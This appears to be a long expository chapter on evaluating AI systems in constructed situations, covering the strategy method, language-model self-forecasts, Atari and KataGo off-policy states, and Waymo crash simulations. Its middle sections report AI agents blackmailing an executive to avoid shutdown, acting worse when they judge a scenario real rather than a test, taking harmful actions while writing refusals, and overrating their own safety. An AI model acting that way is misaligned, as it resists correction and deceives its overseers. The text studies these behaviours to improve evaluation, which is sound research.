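Accommodating is better by 2ε, however small ε is. An equilibrium passes the test if each player's plan remains a best response to some pattern of slips as their probabilities shrink towards zero. The plan to fight fails because it is not a best response to any such pattern. The test also applies to some decisions that subgame perfection does not restrict. If the incumbent sees that someone has entered but not whether they built a large or a small factory, no separate game begins at its decision, but slips still give both cases a positive probability.

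Both criteria describe what a rational incumbent with these payoffs would do. A real incumbent may fight because it is angry or because it hopes to deter later entrants. It may also have learned its plan by trial and error. If ε is 0.001, fighting lowers its average payoff by only 0.002 per game, so training may leave either response in place, as it may for the robot at the fork. Finding out what a particular player does after entry requires an experiment.

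### The strategy method

Experimental economists have long faced this problem with human subjects. In the direct-response method, a subject sees what the other player did and then chooses. In the strategy method, the subject states a choice for every contingency before learning which one occurs, and the experimenter carries out the choice that applies. The strategy method goes back to a 1967 article by Selten. In his version, subjects first played practice rounds in the ordinary way and then wrote down a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most later experiments skip the practice rounds.

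*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) gives an example in which the strategy method yielded many more observations. A first player could take a fixed payoff for both players or pass the decision to a second player, and only five of 66 pairs reached the second player's decision. Direct response would have yielded five observations of second players' choices, but the strategy method yielded 66. Falsely telling the other second players that the decision had come to them would also have yielded 66, but experimental economists do not allow themselves to deceive subjects, whereas evaluators of AI systems routinely deceive the system when they construct a situation.

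Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine had mixed results. This is reassuring on the whole, but some of the experiments were small, and failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that the methods agree. In several experiments, subjects stated a choice and could revise it once they knew the situation. Few did, which may be because their first answer was accurate or only because people dislike changing their minds.

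The clearest pattern, found in all five studies that allowed the comparison, is that people punished the other player or rejected a poor offer more often when they were in the situation than when they planned for it. In an experiment by Brosig and colleagues, 42% of subjects paid a small amount to punish a selfish choice they had just seen, while none of those who decided in advance planned to do so. When punishment was expensive, the two groups hardly differed. Trust games, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return, gave conflicting results. Casari and Cason found that people returned 12.6 units on average in the situation and 7.4 under the strategy method, but an experiment by Solnick found almost no difference.

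Brandts and Charness expected emotion to matter more generally, but games that involved emotions did not differ significantly from those that didn't. All four clear differences came from experiments with at most two contingencies. Three of the four came from games that subjects played only once, which fits the view that experience reduces the effect of how the experimenter asks. These last two patterns are tentative because there are so few studies.

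An incumbent that fights punishes the entrant at a cost to itself, and the punishment studies suggest that people do this more often than they say they will. However, game theory treats the plan to fight as an empty threat, and Brandts and Charness also describe an experiment on such threats by Schotter and colleagues, with a game much like the entry game. People were much more likely to use an empty threat when they saw the game as a table of complete plans than when they saw it as a tree of successive moves. An evaluator therefore can't correct stated choices by always adjusting them in the same direction.

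Comparisons between stated choices were more accurate than their levels. In an earlier experiment by Brandts and Charness, subjects could punish a partner who had treated them badly, and some of these partners had also lied about their intentions. Under the strategy method, 28% of subjects punished the liars and 12% punished the honest partners. When subjects were placed in the situation, 56% and 27% did. The stated choices were too low by about half, but they correctly showed that lying roughly doubles the punishment rate. The survey found no effect that appeared under the strategy method but not in direct responses, though at least one appeared only in direct responses.

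### Asking a language model

A language model receives and produces text whether an evaluator asks it about a situation or places it in one. Asking produces a statement about an action, whereas in the constructed situation the output is the action itself, such as a command that deletes a file.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, illustrate how far the inputs can differ. Their example question says that the model works at an AI company, that its weights (the numbers that make up the network) will be retired tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. Their example of what an agent in that position might receive contains colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade to a new version, and a folder of deployment instructions. None of this mentions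 copying, so the agent would have to work out that it was about to be replaced, think of copying itself, and carry this out over many steps. A model that truthfully says it would refuse to copy itself could therefore fail to notice, when acting as an agent, that it had the opportunity.

A model's words and actions can differ even within a single situation. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests models that can call tools and covers 16,822 cases in which a model responded with a substantive call. According to the judge model, 8.57% of these cases combined a harmful action with a written refusal or ethical objection. For Llama-4-Scout, the share was 137 of 272, or about half. Three other models made no substantive calls, so the share is undefined for them. An evaluator who read only the text would have counted many of these cases as refusals.

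A promise given beforehand may carry no information either. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents based on three models stated how committed they were to their rules and then came under pressure to break them. Every agent expressed strong commitment in every run, but under the baseline condition the agents broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the agents always expressed strong commitment, their statements could not help predict which runs would go wrong. The paper notes that questions about specific rules might separate the agents better, but it did not test this.

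*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether models can forecast their own behaviour. It covers nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Each evaluation has several conditions. For giving up correct answers, each condition is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model backs down in that subject. Blandfort and Pawar then asked the models for this rate directly, with questions of the form "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you ...?"

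The answers were scored by their correlation with the measured rates across conditions, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, shown the items | 0.28 |
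| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers reflect a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Asking a model about itself mainly added a flattering bias. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, the rates that models gave for themselves from a description were 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for a generic agent.

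These correlations measure whether a model can rank the conditions, which is harder than answering one yes-or-no question about a clear case. Models do somewhat better at predicting their answer to a single prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 predicted their own answers with some success, and in which models trained to predict their own behaviour outperformed other models trained to predict that same behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models' forecasts of that behaviour improved, but the training also changed the behaviour.

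A well-chosen question can predict a model's behaviour better than a loosely similar scenario. Blandfort and Pawar also had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions, and measured what the tested models did in them. The correlation with behaviour in the original tests was only 0.14. It was 0.22 when the tested models were instead asked to choose which of two described situations they would be more likely to misbehave in. An evaluator who builds a scenario therefore has to match the details of the situation they want to predict behaviour in.

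### Stated and revealed preferences

Other studies compare what models say they value with what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses economists' distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. But in research on language models, a "revealed" preference is often the model's answer to a more detailed question.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* how much the comparison between stated and revealed preferences depends on the permitted answers. They had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between two actions in each of 3,000 described dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side in both parts, its two rankings of the values had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the part about values,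 the correlation rose to about 0.7, because weak preferences dropped out of the ranking. When models could give these answers in both parts, the correlation fell to near or below zero for many of them, because they took a side too rarely to produce a stable ranking. A single reported gap between stated and revealed preferences is therefore hard to interpret unless both parts offered suitable options.

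Some recent studies attach consequences to the choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from models' answers and used them to predict choices in games. It compared the predictions with the actual choices only in the final round, where there are no later moves to plan for, so poor foresight could not explain a mismatch. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the model obtained for itself. The effects on its partner and the environment varied with the game and the model.

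### The blackmail scenario

The best-known constructed situation of this type comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. The tested model manages email at a fictional company and can send messages itself. It learns from the emails that an executive intends to shut it down and is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, and the evaluators record whether the model threatens to expose him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that agents from all leading developers resorted to blackmail, in up to 96% of cases.

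Blandfort and Pawar reused this scenario and two others from the study, one about leaking secrets and one about letting a person die. They showed the models the complete material, about 12,000 characters per condition, and asked how likely they were to misbehave. Almost every answer was 0%. This matched the measurements for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Neither model misbehaved in any of its 480 runs, 20 in each of 24 conditions, which puts an upper 95% bound of about 0.6% on each model's average rate. But seven of the twelve model settings misbehaved often enough for their rates to vary measurably between conditions, and their answers were also near 0%, so the answers did not distinguish the models that behaved well from those that did not.

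The newer models may also have a clean record because they recognise the constructed situation as a test. Lynch and colleagues investigated this by telling Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment, then sorting the runs by what it said. It blackmailed the executive far more often in runs where it said the situation was real.

This difference affects any single rate measured in such a scenario. Suppose a model blackmails in 50% of the runs it calls real and 10% of those it calls a test. If it calls half of the runs a test, the overall rate is 30%. A more convincing version of the scenario, which the model calls a test in only a quarter of runs, would give 40%, even though the model behaves the same way given each belief. A model that believes it is being tested may also be doing much the same thing as a model that is asked what it would do.

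However, the evaluators did not assign the beliefs. The statement and the decision came from the same reasoning, so a run already heading towards blackmail may have been more likely to call the situation real. The comparison therefore does not show that the belief changed the behaviour, or what the model would do in a real company. Experiments that resample the reasoning from a chosen sentence onwards test causation more directly.

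### When a stated choice is enough

A stated choice is enough when the statement itself has consequences. The entrant in the market responds to the announced plan, and a person who asks a model for advice acts on its answer. A stated choice is also useful as a first screen. If a model says it would leak a file, the evaluator has good reason to build the situation, but a model's statement that it would not is weak evidence of safety.

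For anything else, the evaluator should first compare the two methods in a pilot, using a scenario that is close to the target and easy to construct. The model should get the same material with both methods, with only the final request changed, so that missing details can't cause a difference. Suppose the model says in 2 of 100 runs that it would leak the file, but leaks it in 14 of 100 when it has the file and the means to send it. The difference is 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.7, which is large enough that the evaluator shouldn't rely on the stated answers. To compare two versions of a scenario, the evaluator can run both versions with each method. The stated choices may still be usable if they change between versions in the same way as the model's actual choices, even when their level is wrong, as in the punishment experiment.

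The pilot must also be large enough to catch the failures that matter. An agent has to do what it said it would in all of 60 runs before the 3/N bound on its failure rate falls to 5%. The pilot should include conditions where the system is known to misbehave. If the system says it would "never" misbehave there too, that answer shouldn't be trusted just because it matches the system's good behaviour elsewhere.

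## Starting a system from a state it did not reach

To measure a conditional failure rate, an evaluator needs states from the scenario and a way to put the system into them. Most simulators can load any state they can represent. Interpreting the result is harder, because a constructed state usually differs from the system's normal states in more ways than the one being studied.

### Four ways to make a starting state

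Witty and colleagues used four methods on an agent that plays a video game. In the method closest to the agent's own behaviour, the agent plays normally for n steps, takes k forced random actions, and then resumes normal play. The rules, the starting point and nearly all of the history are the same as in ordinary play, and the resulting state is certainly reachable. However, random moves often cancel out, so the agent may end up where it would have gone anyway. They can also end the game, and if the evaluator drops those runs, the remaining states come mostly from moments when random moves did no harm.

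In an agent swap, a different trained agent plays the first n steps before the agent being tested takes over. The rules and the starting point stay the same, and the evaluator can produce thousands of states without recruiting human players. But the resulting states can differ in many ways at once, such as which parts of the board are cleared and where the enemies are. Two agents with similar training may also play so alike that the swap changes very little.

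A person can play the opening instead. These human starts usually differ more from the agent's own play, partly because people may explore or amuse themselves rather than maximise the score. The person's skill also affects the agent's score. A strong player may hand over a safe position in which most of the easy points are already gone, and a low score from there is weak evidence of the agent's ability.

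The evaluator can also edit the simulator's hidden state, the variables from which it draws the screen, such as each enemy's position. The evaluator can change one variable at a time, so this method suits questions about causes, but the edited state may be unreachable, much harder than the original or even impossible to play. A mid-game edit can also contradict the rest of the agent's input. The agent that Witty and colleagues tested received the current screen and the three before it, so an enemy moved mid-game would have appeared to jump. They made all their edits before play began.

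An easy check applies to all four methods. The evaluator saves a state from the agent's ordinary play, loads it and lets the agent continue. If the results differ from those of uninterrupted games by more than chance would explain, loading has changed the agent's behaviour, perhaps by erasing some of its memory.

### The Amidar experiment

In Amidar, the player moves along a grid of lines and earns a reward the first time it crosses each line segment. The game ends when one of five enemies touches the player. Witty and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Its reward during training stopped improving after about 50 million actions.

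The researchers made reachable states by all three methods that leave the simulator unedited. For the random actions, k was 10 or 20. Five differently trained agents supplied states for the swaps, and no agent received states from its own games. Four people played 30 games each, and the researchers drew 75 stretches of play longer than 1,000 steps from those games. In every case, the researchers took states every 100 steps, from step 100 to step 900.

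The unreachable states came from five kinds of edit: adding a line segment, marking one to four segments as already filled, shifting one enemy by up to 20 steps along its path, removing one to four enemies, or starting the player somewhere else on the board.

They recorded the total reward the agent earned from each state and the error of its value estimate,

$$\text{error}(s)=\hat v(s)-v_\pi(s)$$

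where v̂(s) is the future reward the network predicts in state s and v_π(s) is the reward its policy actually obtains from there, with later rewards discounted. The second measure helps because some states offer little reward to any player. An agent that earns nothing in a hopeless position has not necessarily misjudged it, but an agent that expected a large reward there has.

Small edits sharply reduced the agent's reward. In one example, filling one segment cut the reward by about a factor of ten, although the board was at least as close to completion. The worst results came from filled segments and new starting positions. The agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had crossed a single segment.

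On the ordinary board, the value errors were small and about as often negative as positive. In the off-policy and unreachable states, the agent's value estimates were always higher than the reward it obtained. Witty and colleagues also found that the error was largest where the reward was lowest, and took this as a sign that the agent's choice of actions depends on how accurately it estimates the value of states. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the error is calculated from the obtained reward. If the network predicts 100 on two boards and the agent earns 100 on one and 10 on the other, the errors are 0 and 90. The result does show that the predictions did not fall with the reward.

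Part of the optimism may come from the way these networks learn. A Q-network adjusts its estimate for one state towards the reward it receives plus its highest estimate for the next state, and the highest of several inaccurate estimates tends to be too high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) show that when the estimates for m equally good actions have errors uniformly random between −1 and 1, the highest is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. For five actions this is 0.67, even though the errors average zero. Their Double DQN reduces the effect by using one network to pick the action and an older copy of it to supply the value.

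The Amidar agent was trained with this correction and still overestimated. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the improvement on states that the agents visited in their own games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), which reports a further reduction in overestimation across 57 Atari games, also computes the error from the agent's own games. Experience eventually corrects an estimate that is too high, but only in states the agent visits, so accurate values in ordinary play do not rule out large errors elsewhere.

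More varied training helped. An agent that took 50 random actions at the start of each training game earned almost twice the baseline agent's reward, both from human starts and from all five kinds of edited board, and it also beat the baseline in every other condition. When one enemy had been shifted, its reward came close to that of an agent trained only on boards with shifted enemies.

### Checking that the state can be played

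A low score in an edited state is evidence of failure only if some policy could have done better. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent for each kind of edit. The table gives each benchmark agent's average reward as a percentage of the baseline reward.

| Edit | Reward of the benchmark agent |
|---|---|
| One segment added | 94% |
| Player starts elsewhere | 90% |
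| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy shifted | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

On boards with filled segments or new starting positions, the benchmark agents earned most of the usual reward, so a network of this type can play those boards. The tested agent's collapse on them is therefore due to its training.

The 14% most likely comes from a failure in the benchmark agent's training that the removal of enemies did not cause. Removing enemies is unlikely to make the game almost unplayable, since contact with an enemy is what ends a game. The enemies in this simulator also follow a fixed timetable, so an agent that repeated its exact moves from the ordinary board would avoid the remaining enemies as before and should earn about the usual reward.

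A benchmark agent gives only a lower bound on what is possible. A high score proves that the state is playable, but a low score may only mean that the benchmark agent plays it badly. If the benchmark agent fails, a tested agent can outscore it without handling the state well. The benchmark can't be used to judge scores on the boards that are missing some of their enemies, so the evaluator has to establish what a good score would be by other means.

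Repeating known moves is often a simpler check than training another agent. It also works for the filled segments if filling a segment changes only the reward for crossing it. The moves that succeed on the ordinary board would then lose at most the reward for four of the 88 segments, so a player that repeated them without looking at the screen would easily have beaten the trained agent on the boards where the agent stood still. The check fails for a shifted enemy, which may now be in the way, and for a new starting position, from which the same moves lead elsewhere. In those cases the benchmark agent, a search program or a competent person has to play the successful game.

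### Human starts and published Atari scores

Human starts were already in use for a different purpose, to test whether an agent could do more than repeat a memorised sequence of moves. The standard Atari simulator is deterministic, so an agent that always begins at the same point can do well by learning one long sequence. Researchers usually guarded against this by having the agent do nothing for a random number of frames before it took control. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues added a stricter test in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). For each of 49 games, they started the agent from 100 random moments in a professional player's games and counted only the points it scored itself.

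They reported scores on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 100 is that of a professional:

$$100\times\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

By this measure, the original DQN's median score across the games was 93.5 with the idle starts and 47.5 with the human starts. Its score fell in 43 of the 49 games. In Wizard of Wor it went from 67 to −15, which is worse than random play.

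The raw points show that some of these changes have little to do with the agent.

| Game | DQN's points, idle starts | DQN's points, human starts | Professional's points, idle starts | Professional's points, human starts | DQN's scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 740 | 133 | 1,676 | 1,540 | 44 → 8 |
| Assault | 3,359 | 3,332 | 1,496 | 629 | 246 → 685 |
| Beam Rider | 6,846 | 8,672 | 5,775 | 14,961 | 120 → 57 |

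In Amidar, the agent scored far fewer points from the human starts than from the idle starts. In Assault, it scored almost the same, but its scaled score nearly tripled because the professional's reference score was much lower. In Beam Rider, it scored more points, but its scaled score fell. The two tests also had different time limits: five minutes for the idle starts and 30 minutes for the human starts, including the time the professional had already played. The fall in the median is therefore only a rough measure of how much the unfamiliar states hurt the agent. A cleaner comparison would use the same time limit for both kinds of start and also report raw points.

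The choice of starting states also affected how systems compared. Nair and colleagues built a version of DQN that learned from 100 copies of the game at once. This version beat the original in 31 games with idle starts and in 41 with human starts. Nair and colleagues suggest that the parallel copies exposed it to more states during training. Van Hasselt and colleagues adopted human starts as an additional test of Double DQN, because a score from the usual starting point could not show whether the agent had learned more than one good route through the game.

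### Positions that self-play seldom produces

A program that learns by self-play chooses both sides' moves, so it practises mainly against threats it already knows how to make. Idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. KataGo's weakness with large rings of its own stones shows that real training runs stop well short of equilibrium.

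Wang and colleagues found this weakness without editing any boards. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict the replies. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, that adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another adversary against the protected program, and it discovered the attack on rings.

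KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Against the protected KataGo, the adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo used no search and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits. Against the unprotected program, it won 72% of 50 games even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search helped, but not enough to make KataGo safe. KataGo's value estimates also resembled those in Amidar. For most of a typical losing game, it predicted a win with more than 99% confidence, often until one move before it lost the ring.

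When an opponent steers a system into a state through play, that state has a real history, which it would lack if stones were added to the board. But the opponent was trained to reach positions that KataGo plays badly, not a random sample of unfamiliar ones. The win rates therefore measure how KataGo fares against a determined opponent, not how it handles unusual positions in general.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the trained adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. People also used the attack successfully against other Go programs, but the adversary, which had practised only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An evaluator who relied on those two figures would have concluded that the weakness was largely specific to KataGo.

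KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This applies the technique of a constructed test to training. By May 2023 the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the attack.

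Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training. A new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. It used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rules then barred it from recapturing. Another adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits, again by surrounding a ring of stones.

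They also tried two defences of their own. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The resulting program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% at 512 visits. The other defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but attacks on rings beat that program too. Tseng and colleagues therefore consider self-play a likely cause, though they did not test a strong Go program trained without it.

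As of May 2024, KataGo was harder to beat this way than in 2022 but still lost to new adversaries. The original adversary's games no longer revealed the weakness, because KataGo's training had covered those positions. Any fixed set of constructed states will likewise stop revealing a weakness once developers train on it. To find out whether a more recent version of KataGo is safe, an evaluator would have to train a new adversary against it, using enough compute that the adversary's failure to win would be evidence of safety.

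### Choosing the hand-over point

The hand-over point is the moment when the tested system takes control. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. The driving system takes half a second to react and can then brake at 8 metres per second squared, so the car travels 10 metres before braking and another 25 metres before it stops.

The name "stationary lorry ahead" could describe four different tests, depending on how far from the lorry the system takes over. At 150 metres, the system can slow down gently, and a success mainly shows that it noticed the lorry in time. A hand-over at 40 metres tests emergency braking. At 30 metres, a collision is unavoidable, but good braking reduces the speed of impact to about 9 metres per second. At 10 metres, the car hits the lorry at full speed before the brakes take effect, so a good system gets the same result as a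 bad one with the same reaction time.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, faced this choice when it simulated its driving system in real fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started from the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside firm, which did not know who would use the results, reconstructed how the vehicles had moved. In 72 of the crashes, the researchers could replace at least one human driver with Waymo's system. They simulated the system in place of 52 initiators, who had made the first unexpected move, and 39 responders, who had to react to it.

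The researchers gave Waymo's system control well before the other vehicle came within range of its sensors, so that it was driving steadily, in its usual manner, when the two met. If the original driver had been speeding, however, the system would have reached the junction later, because it keeps to the speed limit, and missed the other vehicle altogether. The researchers therefore shifted the system's starting position so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The other vehicle then followed its course without trying to avoid a crash, even if the real driver had braked.

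| Outcome | Initiator (52) | Responder (39) |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 52 | 32 |
| Less severe collision | 0 | 4 |
| Collision unchanged | 0 | 3 |

The system got a perfect result as initiator because it never entered the 52 dangerous situations. In the crashes where a human had run a red light, for example, the researchers first gave the simulated car a green light to work out the timing, then ran the test with the light on red, and the car stopped. None of the 52 runs involved an urgent manoeuvre, which the study defines as braking harder than half the acceleration of gravity or swerving above a certain rate. The result is evidence that the system seldom starts the kinds of crashes that humans start, but the runs didn't test what it would do if, say, a sensor fault had already carried it past the red light.

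The 52 runs without a failure are a small sample, even as evidence about starting crashes. If they were independent draws from all such situations, the 3/N rule would give an upper 95% bound of about 6% on the failure rate. The researchers ran each case five times and counted the worst outcome, but the repetitions hardly varied and don't make the sample larger. The crashes also come from human driving. A driving system may cause crashes in ways that no human driver does, and Scanlon and colleagues note that this method cannot find them.

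The responder results combine the two kinds of success. In 20 of the 32 avoided collisions, the system needed no urgent manoeuvre, typically because it had slowed early. In the other 12, it braked hard or swerved. In all four less severe collisions, a vehicle turned left across the system's path at the last moment, and the system took evasive action. In the three unchanged collisions, another vehicle struck the system from behind, twice at a traffic light, and the system had little or no chance to respond.

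An evaluator interested in recovery can therefore set aside the 20 cases where ordinary driving was enough and the three where the system could do almost nothing. In the remaining 16, the system avoided 12 crashes, or 75%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 50% or 90%. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) pooled both roles in its headline, which accurately stated that the system avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which it was struck from behind. However, 52 of the 88 successes come from initiator cases, which by design begin before anything has gone wrong.

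Each crash had only one reconstruction, usually without the surrounding traffic, and some of the avoided collisions at junctions were near misses that slightly different speeds might have turned into crashes. Moving the system's starting position also assumes that the other driver would have acted the same way. A driver who turned left in front of a speeding car might have waited for a slower one to pass, or turned safely in front of it.

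A late hand-over would avoid some of these problems but create others. If the system took control one second before the collision, at the original car's position and speed, the result would depend only on how well the system recovers. But it might start at 20 miles per hour over the limit, a speed it would hardly ever reach by itself, and a collision might be due to the human driver's speed. The solvability check is essential here, because if no braking or steering after the hand-over could prevent the crash, the case belongs in a test of how much the system reduces the harm.

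Waymo later isolated recovery in a different way. *Collision avoidance effectiveness* compares the system with a reference model called NIEON in the same Arizona crashes. It uses only responder cases and excludes those in which another vehicle struck the system from behind. The reference model repeats the system's behaviour up to the start of the conflict, so any difference in outcome comes from what each does afterwards. The comparison therefore leaves out the benefit of slowing down early, and cannot show whether Waymo's system gets into fewer conflicts than a human driver would.

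An evaluator with a simulator can measure both effects by moving the hand-over point in steps, for example from ten seconds before the expected collision to half a second before it. At each step, the evaluator records how often the system gets into the conflict and, among those runs, how often it recovers. Early hand-overs show how well the system avoids the conflict, and later ones show how late it can take over and still recover.

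## Scoring single decisions along a recorded path

The later the tested system takes over, the less of the run it controls, and in open-loop scoring it controls only single decisions. The evaluator takes a path recorded from a human or another system, asks the tested system for its next decision at each point, and compares the answer with the recorded one. Unlike in closed-loop scoring, the answer doesn't change what the system sees next, because the test always moves on to the next recorded point. For example, if a driving system steers left where the road bends right, the next image still shows the car in the middle of its lane, because the human driver kept it there.

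Open-loop scoring needs no simulator, and the evaluator can score all the points in parallel. A recording also stays the same between tests, whereas a live website may change. Live tests can be expensive too. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), one run of 300 tasks on live websites cost between about $170 and $1,600 for the leading agents.

### How errors compound

Suppose a system has to follow a path for 100 steps, errs with probability 0.01 at each step, and can never return once it has left the path. On a recorded path its stepwise accuracy is 99%. When it acts by itself, the probability that it is still on the path after t steps is 0.99^t, so the expected number of steps off the path is

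$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37$$

About 63% of the runs leave the path at some point, and those that leave early spend most of their steps off it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on this effect for policies that imitate an expert. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost when the policy π acts by itself, and J(π*) is the expert's. If ε is the policy's average error rate in the states that the expert visits, then

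$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same states as the expert, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most the policy's error rate at step t of the expert's path. From then on, the policy can lose at most 1 per step, or T in total. The error rates sum to Tε over all T steps, and multiplying by the maximum loss T gives the bound T²ε.

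In the example the bound is 100, which places no limit on a run of 100 steps. When errors are rare, however, the number of steps spent off the path does grow roughly with T². With an error rate of 0.1%, the system spends about 4.9 steps off the path in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many.

Another system might also err in 1% of steps on the path, but return to it with probability 0.5 at each step after a mistake. It would spend only about 1.9 of its 100 steps off the path. Both systems would get an open-loop score of 99%, because open-loop scoring doesn't test either system in the states that follow its own mistakes.

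A later result by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, makes the role of these states explicit:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$$

Here ε_own is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches by itself, and u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose an expert could always return to the path in one step, so that u is 1. The system that never recovers acts wrongly in 37% of its own states, so its bound is 1 × 100 × 0.37 = 37. For the system that recovers, ε_own is about 2% and the bound is about 2. The evaluator has to run the systems to find this difference.

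Ross and colleagues use the same idea for training. Their method, DAgger, runs the policy, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the policy reached, and trains on the answers. An evaluator could use this procedure to score single decisions along the tested system's own path, but would again need a simulator or a real environment, as well as an expert who can judge unfamiliar states.

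### Steering error and driving

The theory allows a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results but doesn't determine its size in practice. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA driving simulator, varying the training data, network size and training method. They tested each network at several stages of training. In the open-loop test, the network predicted an expert's steering angle from recorded images. In the closed-loop test, it steered the car on 25 routes through traffic.

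In a town and weather that the networks had not seen in training, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed routes was only 0.39 in absolute value. This covers only the half of the results with the smallest errors. The narrower range may have lowered the correlation, but developers usually have to choose between networks that are all reasonably good. Noise in the success rates also lowers the correlation, since a rate based on 25 routes has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

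Two of the networks had similar average steering errors, but one completed most trials and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The network that crashed made a large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average.

The correlation improved when the test images covered more than normal driving. It rose to 0.54 when the recording included moments when the researchers had disturbed the steering, and to 0.77 with images from two additional cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. A sideways image resembles the view from a car that has turned out of its lane, so the network had to predict how to get back. Counting how often the error exceeded a set fraction of the correct angle also improved the correlation, to 0.64, without new images.

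Codevilla and colleagues also tested these measures for choosing between networks. They made 12 comparisons, each between two to four networks that differed in one respect. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in six comparisons, only slightly more than the four or five expected from choosing at random. The network that scored best on the measure based on a fraction of the correct angle was the best driver in ten.

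### When the better forecast comes from the worse driver

The relation can even be negative. The nuPlan benchmark, built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, tests planners, the parts of driving systems that decide where the car should go. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planner's eight-second forecast of the car's path matches what the human driver did. Its closed-loop score comes from letting the planner drive in a 15-second simulation, where it loses points for faults such as collisions, leaving the road and slow progress. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared several planners on 1,118 scenarios. The closed-loop scores below are from simulations in which the other cars react.

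| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, from the car's own motion and the lane's centre line | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
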